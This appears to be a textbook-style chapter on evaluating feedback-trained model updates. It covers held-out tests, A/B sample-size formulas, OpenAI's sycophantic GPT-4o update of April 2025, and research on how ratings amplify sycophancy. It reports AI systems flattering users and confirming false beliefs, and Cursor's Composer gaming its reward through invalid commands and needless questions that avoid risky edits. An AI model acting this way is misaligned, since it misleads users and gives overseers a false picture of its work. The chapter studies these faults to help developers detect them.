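Training on feedback can raise the reward or lower the loss and still produce a worse model, because both numbers come from the feedback itself. Before an update reaches everyone, developers therefore run a series of checks, usually starting with the cheapest:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out preferences, from users left out of training | An update that suits only the users it trained on | Any bias that all users share |
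| Tests of earlier abilities | Forgetting, such as worse mathematics | Abilities that no test covers |
| Tests for specific bad habits | Known faults, such as flattery | Faults that nobody has thought of |
| Use by experts | Unexpected faults of tone or judgment | Rare faults, and those that depend on who is asking |
| A trial on a small share of users | Trouble with real requests | Rare or delayed harm, and faults that users like |
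| Staged release to more and more users | Faults too rare to show up in the trial | Harm that takes longer to appear than the stages last |

If a fault gets past all of these, the developer can roll back, or return users to an earlier version. A rollback stops the harm but doesn't undo what a phone agent has already done, such as buying the wrong tickets. The faulty version's feedback records also remain in the store, and the developer can keep them out of later training only if each record includes the model version.

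### Tests before users get the update

Held-out users rated only old answers, so the developer needs a way to predict how they would rate new ones. Han and colleagues used their reward model for hearts to score ten versions of Meta's model on the same 10,000 requests. They then compared each version's average score with the change in the share of replies that received a heart when real users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, so the score is a good guide to whether an update will earn more hearts. They recommend using it only alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because it mainly reflects a positive tone.

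Tests of earlier abilities are useful only if they resemble the work people do. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes public programming benchmarks as only loosely related to how useful a model is, because they specify tasks in more detail than programmers do and their answers may have leaked into training data. Cursor built its own benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' sessions. The median request is 390 characters long and requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two public benchmarks. Cursor runs these tests on a fixed copy of its production system, so a change in the score comes from the model, not from an editor update. The engineers' work may still differ from that of Cursor's customers.

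Cursor also tests for particular habits, such as editing code when the user has only asked a question, or handling interruptions badly. Some habits appear before anyone has written a test for them. During training, Composer began to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at other times it used no tool except the terminal. Cursor noticed these habits by monitoring the training, and it adds new rewards when it finds behaviour like this.

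### How many sessions a trial needs

In a trial, or A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the groups. The groups will differ a little by chance, so a small improvement is visible only in a large trial. If p₁ is the old rate of complaints and p₂ the new one, the number of sessions needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

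The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance: if the update has no effect, the trial still has a 5% chance of showing a difference. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

Suppose that 10% of sessions draw a complaint and the update reduces this by 3.13%, the size of an improvement that Cursor reported. The new rate is 9.687%, and

n = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0875) / 0.00313² ≈ 142,000

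The same formula gives very different answers for other changes:

| Change to detect | Old rate | New rate | Sessions or replies in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints fall by 10% | 10% | 9% | 13,500 |
| Complaints fall by 3.13% | 10% | 9.687% | 142,000 |
| Hearts rise by 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.1097% | 1.75 million |

The last row uses figures from a trial by Han and colleagues, with about a million requests in each group. They found a significant rise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 19%, but a trial of that size would detect such a rise only a little more than half the time.

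They also assigned users to groups at random but treated every request as independent. Requests from the same person tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is larger. If each person contributes ten sessions, and the correlation between a person's sessions is 0.1, a trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many sessions. The example would then need about 270,000 sessions instead of 142,000.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

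On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users that flattered them and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports this exchange and much of what happened inside the company.

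The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the model can give an honest or a flattering answer about the café:

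| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Reward from ratings | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 75% primary, 25% ratings | 0.675 | 0.525 |
| 50% primary, 50% ratings | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The flattering answer wins once ratings have more than 40% of the weight. Two changes that each moved 25% of the weight towards users' approval would pass if tested separately, but together they would make the flattering answer win.

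Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In the A/B tests, users seemed to like the new version, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back to it daily. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it.

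Some of the experts who tried the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI says their concern was mainly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against the good results from tests and users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

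OpenAI released the new version to everyone in about a day and monitored the results for the next two days. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, because this was the quickest way to reduce the harm. It began the full rollback on Monday and finished around 24 hours later.

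The rollback restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A developer who discovers a new kind of fault should therefore test earlier versions for it before choosing which one to restore.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to let users volunteer for early testing, and promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

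### Why more ratings would not have exposed the problem

The A/B tests used the same kind of evidence as part of the training did. Suppose that a rating is the sum of an answer's quality and a bonus for flattery. If an update lowers quality by 2 points and raises the bonus by 5, ratings rise by 3 in the training data, among held-out users and in the trial. A larger trial would estimate that rise more precisely, but no number of ratings would reveal the drop in quality. Detecting it requires a measurement that flattery can't raise, such as a fact check or a test in which the user says something false.

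Han and colleagues had such a second measurement. They trained one version of Meta's model with a small weight on hearts and another with three times that weight, and compared both with a version trained without hearts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

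The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on experts' comparisons. The last version scored best on hearts, but it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. Users often end a chat with a heart, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The two versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a case of over-optimising a learned reward, and if the trial had counted only hearts, its results would have favoured releasing the last version.

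### How strongly feedback favours agreement

The size of the problem depends on how much people reward agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that once a reward model has learned this preference, training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers are over-represented among high-reward answers. When training optimizes only weakly for reward, the condition is that agreeing with a user's false claim earns a higher average reward than correcting it.

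The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty implies that if agreement raises the reward by 0.5 and β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5 / 0.5) ≈ 2.72. A model that agreed with a false claim 40% of the time would then agree 64% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 2.7%. The same bias therefore increases agreement with false claims far more on subjects where the model was already unsure.

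To find out how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. For 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. On these questions, choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy. On the rest, it reduced sycophancy, so a reward model can also be used to train a model to correct people.

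They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of 0.5 would return the rate to 40%. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty gives the policy closest to ordinary RLHF that doesn't increase sycophancy. They didn't train a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of agreement, and the model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

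They also conjecture that feedback is more biased when the person who wrote the request judges the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that share it. If so, ratings from users are more biased in this way than labels from independent annotators.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found less bias than this might suggest. They graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three public datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less so:

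| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. That is less reassuring for a developer who trains on users' ratings, because visitors to Chatbot Arena, the group most like ordinary users, had by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people judging answers to their own questions, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

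Replacing users with a judge model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with these instructions and with their opposites. For all 20 values, the model inappropriately agreed more often when the instructions favoured the value, on average 39.9% of the time compared with 36.9%. They had picked values likely to have this effect. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Developers can read a judge's instructions before training, but they can't read users' reasons for giving a thumbs up or down.

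### A test for sycophancy

SycoDrift, a test set by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, is an example of a specific test. It contains 3,298 messages from invented users, each labelled by whether the claim deserves agreement. The labels matter because a test that counted all agreement as a fault would favour a model that contradicts people who are right. A judge model grades the answers, and in one check its verdicts matched the human majority on 92% of 299 examples.

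When researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. Developers whose assistants remember users should therefore run the test with memory switched on, or they will underestimate inappropriate agreement.

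### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, much more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. In the process that Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real users' sessions with the current version. It converts the users' responses into rewards, calculates new weights and runs its tests, including CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours.

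Cursor already trained Composer in simulated coding environments. It also uses real sessions because the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than a computer.

The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so, which helps prevent training from overshooting. Suppose Composer asks too few questions, and users respond well when it asks more. Training on that feedback makes it ask more often. If Cursor kept using the same feedback, training would keep pushing Composer to ask more even after it had begun to ask too many, because that feedback would contain no complaints about too many questions. Fresh feedback would include them. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

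In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time to respond | −10.3% |

Cursor gives no sample sizes, starting rates or margins of error. The response time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the first two measures are close to what Cursor trains on, so they could have the same biases. They are still harder to inflate than a thumbs up, because a programmer who keeps bad code usually has to deal with it later.

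### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer issued invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail because doing so gave it a higher average reward than trying. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. With a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. Cursor was discarding examples with invalid commands, so they effectively scored 0. It removed this advantage by counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they discovered the problem.

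The second case was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Asking is right when a request is unclear, but the reward never discouraged it, however often Composer asked. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of Composer's responses containing edits was falling. Cursor then changed the reward function, and the share stabilised.

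In both cases, Composer chose an option that carried no penalty whenever an attempt looked likely to lose points. Cursor deliberately uses the same kind of scoring in Tab to discourage poor suggestions. Before training, a developer can list every action that scores zero and consider how the model would behave if it chose each one much more often.

The needless questions also show why success rates should be reported with the number of successes. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, Composer first edits the code in 900 and users keep 630 of the edits, or 70%. Later, out of the same number of requests, it edits only the 500 easiest and users keep 400, or 80%. The success rate has risen by ten percentage points, even though users keep over a third fewer edits.

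Frequent releases can also hide a gradual decline. A developer who releases a version every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. If each scored 0.1 points lower than the one before, most tests would not detect the drop, but the drops would add up to about 3.4 points in a week. The developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed one from weeks earlier, as well as with the previous one.

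### Measuring satisfaction later

OpenAI said in its first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Research from 2026 supports this explanation.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. They used a classifier to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory or telling the user to end a relationship. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the advice or accepted Claude's moral verdict and showed signs of regret, but they stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably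 because they didn't know it was false.

Later feedback can reveal only the harm that people come to recognise. The study is observational and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the study can't show that the harmful part was what people liked. Regret was visible only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it.

A reward model doesn't have to copy this pattern. The same researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 requests designed to draw out harmful answers and chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This did not change the rate of harmful answers much, so the reward model was less biased than users' raw ratings but did not correct the problem.

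In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, only 0.076% had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. By the formula above, detecting a 50% increase in this rate would take about 103,000 conversations in each group, even with a perfect classifier. A large provider can run a trial this large, but an expert who tries the model for a few days is unlikely to see even one severe case.

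Some of the harm also falls on people outside the conversation, who never get to rate the model's answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in which even one exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict with someone else.

Two papers propose collecting judgments over a longer period. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that an immediate rating can mislead when the consequences come later, or when the person learns something relevant only after following the advice. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) suggests using long-term measures, such as signs that users are losing skills, as rewards or limits for training. Using them as rewards would encourage the model to game them, as with hearts and kept edits, so a developer should probably reserve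 at least one for testing.

What the developer measures matters as much as how long it waits to measure it. Retention, or whether people come back, is a long-term measure, but the sycophantic GPT-4o did well on it. Han and colleagues also found that retention is hard to predict from a model's answers. For a phone agent, later events such as a returned order or a refunded ticket are often more informative. For advice, the developer can ask a random sample of users some weeks later how it turned out. The sample has to be random because people who come back to complain or say thanks are not typical of those who took the advice.
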